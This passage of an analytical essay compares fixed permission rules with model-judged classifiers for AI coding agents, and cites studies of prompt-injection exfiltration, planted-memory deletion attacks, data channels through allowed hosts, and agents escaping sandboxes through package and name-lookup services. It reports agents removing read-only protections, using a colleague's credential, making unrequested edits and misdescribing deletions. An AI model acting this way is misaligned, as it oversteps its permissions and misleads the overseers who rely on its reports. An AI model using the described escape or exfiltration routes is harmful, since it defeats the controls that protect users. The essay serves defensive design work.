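A network allowlist is a rule in this sense. A ban on sending confidential material to the wrong people is closer to a standard, and the permission classifier determines what it forbids in each case. An agent may make thousands of calls, so a list is soon worth the effort of writing it. The usual objection, which the counting argument above makes precise, is that a list blocks some harmless calls and allows some harmful ones.

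Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes how precise a law is from when its content is set. A tax code is fixed in advance, yet it draws finer distinctions than a jury would if simply asked what tax was appropriate. An administrator can likewise make fixed rules more precise by listing repositories instead of hosts, though this leaves more to write and read. For agents that run arbitrary programs, this refinement has a limit, stated in the title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026).

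Kaplow also treats the difference between rules and standards as one of degree. If everyone knows that a court will rely on a particular published study, a vague law works almost like a rule. By the same reasoning, a classifier's prose instructions can give useful guidance if people can read them and the model applies them consistently.

### The same action twice

Rules enforced by code always give the same result for the same input while the settings stay the same. A limit enforced by the operating system applies the same way however the agent words the command. A rule that matches a command's text is repeatable only for that text, and according to Anthropic it can miss the same operation written differently. Operators usually want more consistency than that.

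A model can give different verdicts on the same input. A setting called temperature controls how often the model's output departs from the most probable token. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, but *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) notes that the output can still vary with how the server batches requests. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier tests in which models used as judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

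Newer measurements vary about as widely. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether agents had admitted to leaving work unfinished, assessing each of 774 cases eight times on identical input. It gave the same verdict all eight times in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that a specialised model changed its verdict on about 3% of answers from one test set over five passes. A general language model judged 82 items twice and gave the same verdict both times on only 71.

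The lowest figures come from *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), which describes a pipeline for finding security flaws in code. Across ten runs of each prompt, an average of 81% of the runs gave the most common verdict, and only about eight of the 26 prompts produced the same verdict every time. Some of that variation may come from other stages of the pipeline.

None of these judges was a permission classifier, so their rates don't apply directly to one, but the items on which their verdicts changed are more useful. The specialised model's verdict changed only on items where its average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. Most of Opus 4.8's split verdicts depended on whether an agent had claimed its work was complete or had only failed to mention a gap.

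If a classifier blocks a particular action with probability $b$, and its verdicts are independent, two reviews of that action agree with probability

$$b^2 + (1-b)^2$$

This is about 98% for a clear case with $b = 0.01$, but 50% for a borderline case with $b = 0.5$. A high average can therefore hide near-random verdicts on the doubtful actions, which an operator most needs to ask about. Software can make verdicts repeatable by storing them, as AgentBouncer does within a task, but a stored verdict still depends on how the first review happened to go.

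A judge can also be repeatable but biased, for example if it always favours the first of two answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes random instability from systematic bias, sensitivity to the wording of the instructions, and disagreement between models.

A content-based rule is sometimes meant to give different verdicts on the same call, because it also considers whether the user gave permission. *Ajar* (2026) reports tests in which auto mode's verdict on the same call depended on whether the instruction came from the user. An operator who knows only the call therefore can't predict the verdict.

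### How configuration changes a model's choice

A model that answers consistently in one set-up may answer differently after a small change. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested this on models that take actions, not models that review them. The results apply to classifiers only indirectly, though a classifier is also a language model following written instructions. Leong revised the study in October 2026 and warns readers not to cite the August version's headline results.

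In the main test, an agent with a tool for deleting files found a planted note in its stored memory. The note claimed authority for deleting files, and a second note contained an instruction to preserve them. The deletions were simulated. Leong ran 14,294 valid trials with 50 wordings of the planted note on 29 endpoints (named models as a provider serves them) and counted the results in three ways.

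| What counts as a deletion | Average rate | Endpoints above 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A call that names the protected folder | 1.21% | 4 |
| A call that would also remove the protected folder by deleting a folder above it | 12.9% | 13 |
| Any delete call | 20.2% | 16 |

Leong fixed the narrowest definition before collecting the data and chose the middle one after seeing the data. The middle definition seems closer to what the owner of the files would care about, because deleting the parent folder also deletes the protected folder. Eight endpoints never made such a call. The spread shows that the same behaviour can look rare or common depending on the definition, which is a reason for caution about any published rate of this kind.

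The instructions mattered even more for some models. In another test, Leong told GPT-4.1-mini to examine the note before acting. The model made a delete call in 6 of 150 trials with one set of instructions and in all 150 with a longer set, which asked whether the note seemed authentic and ended by telling the model to proceed with the request. The two sets differed in several ways, so the change can't be attributed to any single phrase.

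Switching from a version of the conversation that ended with a tool's output to one that ended with a user message raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate from 19.2% to 54.8% but lowered GPT-4.1-mini's from 28.8% to 5.2%. An operator therefore couldn't have used one model's result to predict the other's. The versions also differed in other ways, such as how many messages they contained.

Results were steady when a test was repeated on the same day. In three sessions with usable data, GPT-4.1-mini made the call in 148 of 150, 146 of 150 and 92 of 93 valid trials. Over longer periods, a model with the same name could behave differently. GPT-5.2's rate was 0% in July, 24.2% on 14 August and 9.3% two days later, though changes in the tests may explain some of the difference. In a closer comparison, with the same kind of prompt and the same policy, GPT-4.1 made the call in 1 of 126 trials on one version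 of the provider's serving system and 16 of 74 on another.

Leong worked alone, released no data and chose endpoints by availability, so these rates don't describe models in general. The finding that results depend on configuration is more convincing than any particular percentage. A company that tests a classifier has tested only one combination of instructions, model and serving system, and should test again when any of them changes.

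Leong also built a fixed check outside the model. In 1,350 trials, it let no model remove a file outside the permitted folder. It refused 34 attempts that a simple comparison of path text would have allowed, because it worked out where each path led. Leong describes this as a test that the code works as written, since the result follows from the design. The check also predictably allowed deletions inside the folder, even when planted instructions prompted them. This happened in 31 of 42 trials where the agent held valid permission for the folder.

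### Stating the verdict beforehand

An operator can read a network allowlist and know that an agent can't reach any host that isn't on it. It is harder to predict whether a whole command will succeed, because the operator may not know which hosts or files the command needs. For example, an installation may fail halfway when one of its packages tries to contact an unlisted server.

People can use software to check in advance how rules will treat a command. OpenAI's *Rules* documents a command that takes a rules file and a proposed command and returns the strictest matching decision, without running the proposed command. Rule writers can also list examples that should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks them when it loads the file. Claude Code warns at startup if a deny or ask rule names a tool it doesn't recognise, which catches many spelling mistakes.

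Anthropic provides a command that prints the classifier's prose rules in force on a machine, including the user's own entries. A developer's exception can override a company's soft denial, so an administrator who reads only the company's list may expect a block that won't happen on that developer's machine. Even with the full list, the administrator has to guess how a model will apply each rule to a particular call.

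The rules also change between releases, so a routine job that passed last month may fail after an update. According to Anthropic, Claude Code 2.1.257 and later block an agent's request for the credentials of the cloud machine it runs on, unless the configuration permits it. From version 2.1.261, the classifier also blocks posting certain links that contain the shared content in their address.

A company that replaces the built-in list with its own copy doesn't inherit new rules, so its rules are steadier but it misses later protections. Claude Code's set-up assistant makes part of this choice for the user. When someone accepts its draft description of trusted places, the assistant saves a full copy of those entries instead of a reference to the current defaults. It normally keeps the reference for the lists of what to allow and block.

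The classifier's model can change even if the rules don't, as it did when Anthropic moved from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. If Sonnet 5 is unavailable, Claude Code falls back on the session's own model or on an Opus model, so two colleagues with identical rules may have different models reviewing their agents' actions. Since version 2.1.302, users can choose the model for the reviews that Claude Code itself requests. This removes one source of change, but the same model's decisions can still vary between runs.

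Even within a single session, people may fail to predict what will be allowed, because the classifier may lose a restriction given in chat when Claude Code condenses the conversation. Anthropic says the instruction file in the project's main folder survives this process. The classifier reads that file, so a rule such as "never force-push" is safer there than in a chat message.

The settings for fixed checks also change. Before version 2.1.302, some unattended runs could start in auto mode if nobody had chosen a permission mode. They now start in manual mode, which denies any call that needs approval unless the operator has arranged for something to approve it. To predict what will be allowed, an operator therefore first needs to know which check will apply.

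### Checking the verdict afterwards

Someone auditing a fixed rule needs the tool call, the rules in force and the version of the program that applied them. Running the check again should reproduce the verdict. A matching verdict shows that the program applied the rule correctly, but not whether a blocked upload was harmless.

*Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), which studies software that gives students recommendations, argues that any variation between runs makes later audits unreliable, because an auditor can't tell from the log which of two answers for the same student was correct. That holds for audits that rerun a decision once and expect a match. But a log can still show what the system decided and what information it had, and an auditor can rerun the judgment a hundred times. If the model originally approved an action but blocks it in 97 of those runs, the approval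 was probably a chance error, while an even split suggests that the rule is ambiguous.

Such an audit needs more records than an audit of a fixed rule. It needs the conversation as the classifier received it, the wording of the rules at that time, and the exact model. Developers can easily lose track of which model they used. In the main runs of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, requests specified the "latest" version of the specialised model, and nobody logged which version answered. Logs from a separate test on the same day showed only one version. Leong adds that even the model name a server returns doesn't prove which model produced the answer.

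Claude Code lists recent denials, and an organisation can add a hook that captures the exact input of each one. The list leaves out actions Claude Code blocked because the classifier gave no usable verdict. It also leaves out approvals, so an auditor looking for dangerous actions the classifier allowed has to search the session's other records.

### Whether an explanation is enough

Supporters of model-judged checks can reply that people don't need to foresee every verdict if each refusal comes with a clear reason. Programmers already work this way with error messages. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a reviewer for programming agents. When the reviewer blocks a command, software undoes the command's effects and gives the agent the reason so it can revise its plan. In OpenAI's snapshot of Codex, the agent continued in a safer way after four of seven denials, but this doesn't show how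 much the explanations helped.

Explaining a denial makes up for unpredictable rules best when the denial causes little delay. An agent that loses a few seconds and tries another command hardly needs to know in advance what will be allowed. But an overnight job that stops at a step nobody expected to be a problem may waste the night, however good the explanation is in the morning. Explaining denials also doesn't help with mistaken approvals, because an approval gives the user no reason to look.

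Explanations can be wrong. Leong had two other models read what agents wrote in trials where they issued a call to delete a folder containing the protected one. In 62% of the 1,647 cases that both judges scored, the agent reported a deletion but also said or implied that the protected folder was safe. These agents were describing their actions rather than explaining a refusal, and no person checked the judges. The result is still a good reason to compare a model's account with the call it actually made.

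When Claude Code blocks an action, it usually gives only a rule's name as the reason, so the user has to guess more. The user can look up the rule's full wording, then add the destination to the trusted list, allow the command or state their intention more exactly. But a label such as "Data Exfiltration" doesn't show whether the classifier blocked the action because of the data or because it misidentified the destination's owner. A user who guesses wrongly might trust a destination when the problem was a customer's details in the file.

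Fixed rules can come with explanations too. In Codex, someone writing a rule can include a justification, which Codex may show when it rejects a command. OpenAI recommends including an alternative, such as another search program. A person writes this explanation once, before any refusal, and everyone who triggers the rule can get the same advice.

Explaining a classifier's verdict helps people predict the next one only if the next one follows from the explanation. A court's decision can guide later cases, but Claude Code's classifier normally treats a user's approval as covering one action. To settle a recurring case, the user has to write a rule. An entry in the classifier's prose rules makes the intended verdict more likely, while a fixed rule decides the outcome for every command it matches.

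## What a location check lets through

A fixed rule about where an agent can act may work as its author intended and still allow serious harm, because it permits anything the agent does in an allowed place. Some of these harms happen because someone drew the boundary too widely, but others happen in places the agent needs for its work.

### The bill as a channel

The problem is much older than AI agents. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else owns. The operating system already stops the program from reading anything else. The program can still do its job badly, which the customer can detect from wrong results, or pass the data to its owner, which usually leaves no evidence.

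Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three kinds. The program might use *storage*, such as a file that its owner can open later. It might use a *legitimate channel*, which is meant to give the owner information. His example is the bill for the service. The owner has to see it, and the program could encode some of the customer's data in it. Or it might use a *covert channel*, which nobody meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on the computer's speed.

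In these terms, a network allowlist is a list of legitimate channels. A package server has to receive a package name, a search engine a query, and a code host a commit. Any message can carry data if the sender can choose what it contains.

According to Lampson, forbidding a confined program to call any other program would stop every leak, but he calls this rule "quite impractical". To prevent leaks through a bill, the customer could instead work out the charge in advance from published prices, so that the program has no choice about it. An easier option is to accept some leakage and limit how much information gets out. A bill in a restricted form might carry only a few bits, or a few tens of bits.

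The same arithmetic applies to agents. Suppose an agent may fetch any of $N$ fixed pages from a permitted site, and someone who shouldn't have the user's data can see which pages it fetches. Ignoring the timing, each fetch reveals at most

$$\log_2 N$$

bits. With 1,000 pages that is about 10 bits, so a 128-bit access key would take at least 13 fetches. If the agent can instead write 200 characters of its own into the address, choosing from 64 possible characters, a single request can carry 1,200 bits. Limiting the form of requests therefore makes a large difference, but a list of hostnames doesn't do it.

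In a 1975 reply to Lampson, Steven Lipner concluded that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little loss of efficiency, while closing covert channels carries an "unreasonable performance penalty", according to lecture slides from Purdue University. Legitimate channels are harder to close for agents than this suggests, because someone can fix the format of a bill beforehand, but an agent's ordinary messages include whole documents and programs.

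### Thirty attempted leaks

Allowlists still stop a lot. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay, 2026) tested a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, in an agent that summarises web pages. The researchers put a secret in the agent's context and planted instructions in the pages telling the agent to send it out. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), but never in 120 runs with ordinary pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer the user received looked harmless, which fits Lampson's remark that leaks leave no evidence.

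Lan and colleagues then tried several defences against one version of the attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs with a recorded attempt | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the agent's instructions | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking outside text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of four domains | 100% | 0% |
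| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |

In all 30 runs with the allowlist, the model followed the planted text and the list blocked the resulting request. Thirty runs would be a small sample for judging a model, but the list makes the same comparison on every request. The researchers chose an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the list, so the result mainly confirms that the allowlist code works.

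The two filters at the bottom of the table inspect content, and no request got past them either, but this result is harder to interpret. The filters act after the model has written a request, so they have no obvious way to stop it from trying. Yet the recorded attempts fell to 23% with one filter and to none with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes reformatted the secret, and that it avoided random-looking values while the filter was on. Reformatting might explain why the word filter reacted so seldom, but then some requests should have got through. The second explanation works only if the model knew about the filter. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the allowlist but weak evidence for or against content inspection.

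The main runs show one weakness of content inspection more clearly. A filter that looks for a complete secret in one message may miss a secret sent in pieces, which is how the planted text asked the agent to send it in half of these runs. The first request contained sensitive data in 26% of the runs with pieces, compared with 97% of the runs where the agent was asked to send the secret whole. A request still reached the attacker in 77% of the runs with pieces. An allowlist blocks the pieces too, because they go to the same forbidden host as the whole secret.

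A list of permitted domains can't help if the attacker receives the data through one of them. Lan and colleagues mention legitimate sites that an attacker has compromised and trusted sites that redirect requests elsewhere. They add that a sandbox offers little protection when the agent's job includes making web requests.

### Services that pass things on

Lampson's rule is that when a confined program calls a second program the user doesn't trust, the system must confine the second program too. The same reasoning applies to hosts. Suppose an agent may contact only its company's ticket system, and the ticket system emails outside customers whenever a ticket changes. What the agent writes can then reach any customer, even though the ticket system is the only entry on the allowlist.

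Let $L$ be the hosts on the list, and let $F(X)$ be everywhere that the services in a set $X$ forward data. The agent's messages can reach

$$L \cup F(L) \cup F(F(L)) \cup \dots$$

An administrator who reads the list learns only $L$. To find the rest, they have to know how each service behaves, including features its owner adds later.

OpenAI met this problem twice in 2026, when agents with no direct route to the internet went through a supporting service instead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in the July incident described earlier, agents escaped their isolation by misusing a package service they were allowed to reach. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot through a name-lookup service that still had internet access, according to OpenAI's incident report, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of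 top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

### Unwanted work in a permitted folder

A location check that lets an agent write in a folder also lets it ruin the files there. Version control can restore committed files, but not an hour of uncommitted notes or a local database with no backup. An administrator can exclude a subfolder that the agent never needs, but the files it is supposed to change have to stay writable, and these are often the valuable ones.

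Agents also make smaller changes that nobody asked for. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) measured how often this happens in three situations. They took 100 real Claude Code sessions from a public collection and cut each one partway through. An *auditor* model then continued the session by writing the user's messages and made-up tool results, while the model under test chose what to do. No real file or account changed. A judge assessed only what happened after the cut. With three models and three situations, this made 900 audits.

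| Situation | What the judge counted | Runs out of 100, by model |
|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions | creating, editing or deleting a file | 6 to 31 |
| The agent's credential fails and a colleague's is nearby | using the colleague's credential | 1 to 6 |
| A file that the task requires changing is read-only | removing the protection or working around it | 87 to 94 |

When the user only asked questions, Kimi K3 changed files in 31 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one run, Kimi K3 edited three files after a user asked why it had made a design choice. A rule based on the project folder would allow these edits, since the same edits would be fine if the user had asked for them. Some of the edits were trivial. A person who checked ten of these audits disagreed with the judge on three, all involving only comments or documents. By that person's stricter standard,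 an estimated 55% of the judge's positive verdicts were right.

A location-based rule would also miss the agent's use of a colleague's credential. The agent was supposed to push to that repository, so the host and the repository were both permitted, and its only mistake was pushing under the colleague's name. The low rates may understate how likely the agent is to use such a credential when it finds one, because in some runs it never came across the credential.

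The study's design limits how far these rates apply elsewhere. It tested no Claude models, though all the sessions came from Claude Code, and the auditor and judge belonged to the same family as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The scenes seem to have been convincing. When another judge compared transcripts with real sessions, it picked the audits as more realistic 42% of the time, about as often as it picked the sessions they continued (43%). No model said outright that it was in a test, though in five of the 900 transcripts the model showed some suspicion of one.

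### A boundary and a removable mark

The read-only file produced by far the highest rates, partly because read-only marks are easy to remove. On most computers, a file's owner can mark it read-only, which makes attempts to write to it fail, but the owner can also remove the mark. An agent that runs under the user's account can usually do the same, so the mark protects against accidents but does little to stop an agent from removing it to finish a task.

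A sandbox can also make a file read-only, as Codex's does with its own settings, but there the kernel refuses the change. The two protections may return much the same error, but only the kernel's restriction is a boundary for an agent, because the agent can't lift it. Bhattarai and Vu's theorem depends on the same condition, that the model can't alter the policy that governs it.

The agents in the audit mostly treated the error as a fault to repair. Some removed the mark, while others replaced the file with a writable copy or rebuilt its functions somewhere else. In one run, Kimi K3 tried six workarounds. GPT-5.6 Terra once tried to remove the ordinary mark and failed because the file also had a second, stronger one. It recognised this as deliberate protection, removed both marks, and finished the work without asking the user.

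An agent could reasonably think that a file in its own project was read-only by mistake, so Lim and Neo repeated the 100 runs with a written rule in the project's instructions that the agent must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer removed or avoided the protection in any run. Kimi K3 still did so in 13 runs. In one of them, it acknowledged the rule and then looked for a way around it. In another, it lifted the protection by reflex, reread the rule, and left the file alone.

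A sentence in the instructions changed these models' behaviour far more than the file system's mark did, though neither could stop a model from changing the file. The sentence worked by telling the model what the user wanted. Its effect varied between models, as the effect of a written list did in Uppala's tests. An operator who needs the file to stay unchanged should therefore have the sandbox protect it.

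### The case for narrower boundaries

People who favour location-based rules can reply that most of these failures come from boundaries that were too wide or incomplete. The package service could do more than supply packages. The name-lookup service could reach the internet from an environment that was meant to be offline. The agent itself controlled the read-only mark, and the colleague's credential was in a file that the agent had no reason to read. An engineer can fix each of these without having a model judge content.

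OpenAI's repairs after the September incident support this reply. The company described "a gap in our controls over network restrictions". It then blocked the route at two independent layers, either of which would have been enough, and limited name lookups to a short list, according to Business Standard. After July it began building stricter isolation, so that compromising one service wouldn't be enough to give an agent access to the internet. Nobody had wanted the agents to reach outside systems, so closing these routes disrupted little legitimate work.

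Independent layers can help a great deal. If two layers each have a 5% chance of missing a given route, and their failures are unrelated, both miss it only 0.25% of the time. The benefit disappears if both layers have the same oversight, for example if neither designer thought of name lookups as a way to send messages.

The reply is less convincing about how engineers will find the gaps. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox involved in the July incident, but the agents still found previously unknown flaws in the package service. About two months later, another agent found a different route out of another environment, and each gap was straightforward to fix once someone knew about it.

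Besides setting narrower boundaries, OpenAI now requires models to monitor the reasoning of its more capable agents whenever they use tools during training and evaluation. Monitoring limits damage only if someone acts on the alerts. CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* reports that in September an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first outside reply, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

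### Where narrowing stops working

Narrowing a boundary works as long as the harmful action and the useful one touch different places. It can protect the colleague's credential, because the agent can do all its proper work without that file. It can prevent unrequested edits only while the user doesn't need any edits. A user who is only asking questions can put Codex in read-only mode, which would block such edits unless a permission prompt is approved. Once the user asks for a repair, the folder has to become writable again, and the agent can then make other changes alongside the repair.

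An operator can protect valuable files by giving the agent a disposable copy of the project, so the original survives whatever the agent deletes. But the agent's work is useful only when someone brings it back into the original, and at that point a person or a program still has to judge the content of the changes and decide which to accept.

OpenAI did something similar for the web in the September training run by giving the agent a stored copy, which lets an agent read pages without sending anything to their owners. This suits research on older material, but not checking today's prices, filling in a form or answering a customer, which all require sending something to a live service.

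Publishing is the hardest case to control by narrowing where an agent can write. An agent restricted to one branch and one folder of a public manual can still paste a confidential plan into a page. The administrator can't prevent this by permitting a smaller location, because an ordinary correction would go into the same file.

Harm can also come from a series of steps that are each acceptable. An agent might read a customer list, which its task requires, and later post a summary to a project channel, which it is also allowed to do. A check that considers one action at a time can't detect this pattern, however narrowly it limits where the agent can act. Lee and Lee identify this kind of failure but don't solve it in their system. They think it is probably the most important threat they list, because a planning agent's job is to break a goal into permitted steps.

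A rule in code could handle this example by blocking the agent from posting to the channel once it has read the customer list. Whether a post is allowed would then depend on what the agent has read as well as where the post is going, so the rule is a simple form of the data labels described earlier.

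## How a plausible justification gets an action approved

A permission classifier has to consider the reasons given for an action, so it can correctly identify an action as dangerous and still approve it because something in the conversation looks like permission. A network allowlist can't make this mistake because it allows or blocks a connection based on its destination, regardless of the reasons given.

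Let $r$ be the chance that a classifier recognises a dangerous action as dangerous, and $e$ the chance that it then accepts an inadequate excuse. Its false negative rate is

$$(1-r) + r\,e$$

The first term is the share of dangerous actions the classifier overlooks, and the second is the share it recognises but excuses. With $r = 0.95$ and $e = 0.12$, the classifier misses about 16% of dangerous actions, and it excused more than two thirds of those. Training it to recognise every danger would only reduce the misses to 12%.

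### Permission that covers less than the action

In most of the misses Anthropic examined when it first tested Claude Code's classifier, the classifier had correctly identified the force push, deletion or infrastructure change but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one example, the user had told the agent to "clean up the PR" (the pull request), and the classifier took this as consent to a force push, which is one way to tidy a pull request but which the user hadn't mentioned. In another, the classifier treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as covering the new one.

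The classifier's instructions already warn against this. Under them, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. Anthropic tried changing the wording further but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. People seldom name both the operation and its target when they ask for something, so a classifier that always required both would block many actions they wanted.

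Models can do better when the permission is written down clearly. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 scenarios in which the proposed operation stays the same and only the evidence of permission changes. For example, an agent may issue a refund while someone's delegation of authority is active, but not after that person withdraws it. Each scenario has two contexts that permit the operation and two that forbid it, so a reviewer that always approves gets half of them wrong. Three people with security experience labelled the contexts independently and agreed on 186 of the 200.

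Two of the eight reviewers tested, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, gave the right verdict on all 160 contexts in the test set. Three others allowed between 6 and 17 of the 80 forbidden operations. Qwen3Guard, which Jing and colleagues included as a control, allowed 72, but it sorts text by whether the content is harmful and has no rule about permission.

Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request in a second, larger set of 1,215, taken from published access-control policies. It let a user called Bob view a folder because he owned a document inside it. Bob did have permission, but only for the document. Approving the force push is the same kind of mistake, except that the classifier has to work out the limits of the permission from "clean up the PR".

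A request that names the exact command may not authorize everything the command does. *Shall We Approve?* reports a test in which the user asked an agent to deploy a project by running a particular program, which also overwrote one of the project's source files. Auto mode approved the command, which the user had requested without knowing that it would damage the source code.

In the tests in *Ajar*, auto mode allowed every call when the user's message contained the instruction to make it. That is correct for a soft denial but would be a failure for a hard one.

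### Keeping the agent's explanation out of the review

The agent might also justify an action by writing that the user implicitly approved it earlier, or that the target definitely belongs to the agent. Anthropic gives both as examples of rationalisations that could lead the classifier to make a bad decision. An agent can produce one without being deceptive, for example if it is honestly mistaken about who owns a branch.

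Claude Code therefore withholds the agent's prose, its descriptions of tool calls, and tool results from the classifier. It also instructs the classifier to judge what a command would really do, so putting a destructive command inside a harmless-looking one shouldn't change the decision.

Anthropic compared this arrangement with two others and found that adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse on a test set of overeager actions. It suggests this is because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. Anthropic describes only the effect of adding both together and gives no figures, so the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right or whether the messages or the tool results did more harm.

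The other version also removed the user's messages, leaving only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions of the three, as one would expect, since it had no user messages to mistake for consent. But it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

The version Anthropic chose hides tool results from the classifier, so the classifier can't always tell where a value came from. Suppose the user asks the agent to cancel a job, and the agent tries to cancel "job abc123". The agent may have found that ID by listing the user's jobs, or it may have made it up. The classifier can't check because it doesn't see the list. Anthropic accepted this loss to protect the classifier from planted instructions. Software could supply a value's source without the surrounding text, as ToolFence does when it gives its judge the name of the tool that produced the value.

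Removing the prose also makes the classifier independent of another safeguard, a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning for signs of bad intent. A model that hides its intentions from the monitor still has to issue the harmful command, which the classifier may block. The monitor may also detect bad intent behind a command that looks harmless.

OpenAI made the opposite choice for Codex, whose reviewer reads the agent's updates and so is more exposed to its account of the facts. Trębacz and colleagues recognise that this account may be biased. They give the decision to a separate model because, they explain, training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle. They also watch for attempts by Codex to game the reviewer. They don't report how the reviewer performs without the agent's updates, so we can't tell from their results which choice is better.

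### Facts in place of reasons

A test in *Shall We Approve?* comes closer to showing what extra context does. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in a container with no network connection and records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and which hosts it tried to contact. A model reads a short report of these effects before deciding whether to keep them. The test compared the model with and without the report on 102 tasks in which a tool did hidden damage to the project. The percentages are the shares of tasks that ended in harm.

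| What the model read | Without the effects report | With the effects report |
|---|---|---|
| The command alone | 44.1% | 1.0% |
| The whole dialogue | 17.6% | 7.8% |

Without the report, the dialogue helped the model a lot. With the report, harm occurred in eight tasks when the model also read the dialogue, compared with one when it didn't. This may be because the dialogue contained the user's request to run the tool, which the model could take as consent to whatever the tool did. The difference is only seven tasks, and the researchers ran each task once, so it could be chance. The benchmark also favours a model that knows nothing about the user's wishes, because no user in it wants the damage.

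The effects report made a much larger difference than the dialogue. It showed the model a fact about the command, that a source file had shrunk to a one-line comment, rather than an argument for it. Software produced the report, so the agent couldn't slant it, although text from the project's own files could still appear in it.

### Rules that no reason can override

Another response is to block some actions regardless of the justification. Anthropic first described the classifier as a single process that checked the block rules, then the exceptions and finally the user's intent. Anthropic later added the hard-deny rules, which no exception or request can override. In the formula above, such a rule sets $e$ to zero and leaves a false negative rate of $1-r$.

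Organisations can add their own hard-deny rules to the built-in one against exfiltration. Anthropic's documentation gives the example of banning the sending of a repository's contents to outside code-review services. A company with such a rule no longer depends on the classifier to judge whether a developer's request covered the upload.

The classifier still has to decide whether the action matches the rule, and a plausible reason can influence that decision. Although claiming that the user approved an upload no longer helps, a claim that the server belongs to the company might still get the upload approved. Only a deny rule enforced in code is unaffected by such claims.

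With an *ask* rule, the person whose consent is in doubt makes the decision. If a user writes one for pushes, Claude Code prompts them before each matching push, even in auto mode, and the classifier can't approve the push for them. This would have prevented the mistake about the pull request, as long as the user read the prompt.

### The developers' own figures

Anthropic tested the original classifier on three sets of actions. It measured false positives on ordinary tool calls by its own staff, and false negatives on real overeager actions and on synthetic attempts to send data out. The last column shows the result a user would have experienced.

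| Test set | Size | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic exfiltration | 1,000 | dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage, in which the model reasons before it answers, removed nearly all the mistaken blocks. But it also approved actions the first stage had flagged, and these made up about three fifths of the missed overeager actions. This fits Anthropic's account of a classifier that detects a danger and then reasons that it is acceptable. The reasoning may not be the cause, though, because the first stage is also instructed to err towards blocking.

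The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic drew the set from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged one afterwards. It therefore excludes actions that nobody noticed, and a classifier might also find those harder to catch.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections. The injection figure covers only attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Recall fell to 90.2% when the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering. They explain that the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with it. If so, some of the fall reflects disagreement about which actions are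 dangerous.

On a third test, the reviewer caught 96.1% of harmful runs. A run counted as caught if the reviewer rejected any action in it. Scoring whole runs makes sense because individually harmless steps can add up to harm, but it also gives the reviewer several chances to catch each run. Trębacz and colleagues don't say how many cases any of the tests contained.

Anthropic's classifier and OpenAI's reviewer both missed overeager actions more often than attacks. We would expect this if a plausible justification makes an action more likely to be approved. An overeager action serves the user's goal, so a loose reading of the request can make it look authorised, whereas an attacker's upload usually has nothing to do with the request and is harder to justify. The test sets also differ in other ways that could affect the result. For example, Anthropic's overeager actions were real, while its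 exfiltration attempts were synthetic.

Readers can't use the two companies' rates to rank their products, because each company chose its own cases and OpenAI's reviewer examines only actions that need to leave the sandbox.

### Comparing the classifier with people

Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. The company later tested how carefully people check. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic reports that the testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

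The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The commands were also plainly dangerous and ought to be easy to recognise, so the classifier's 11% miss rate on them is a poor measure of its main weakness.

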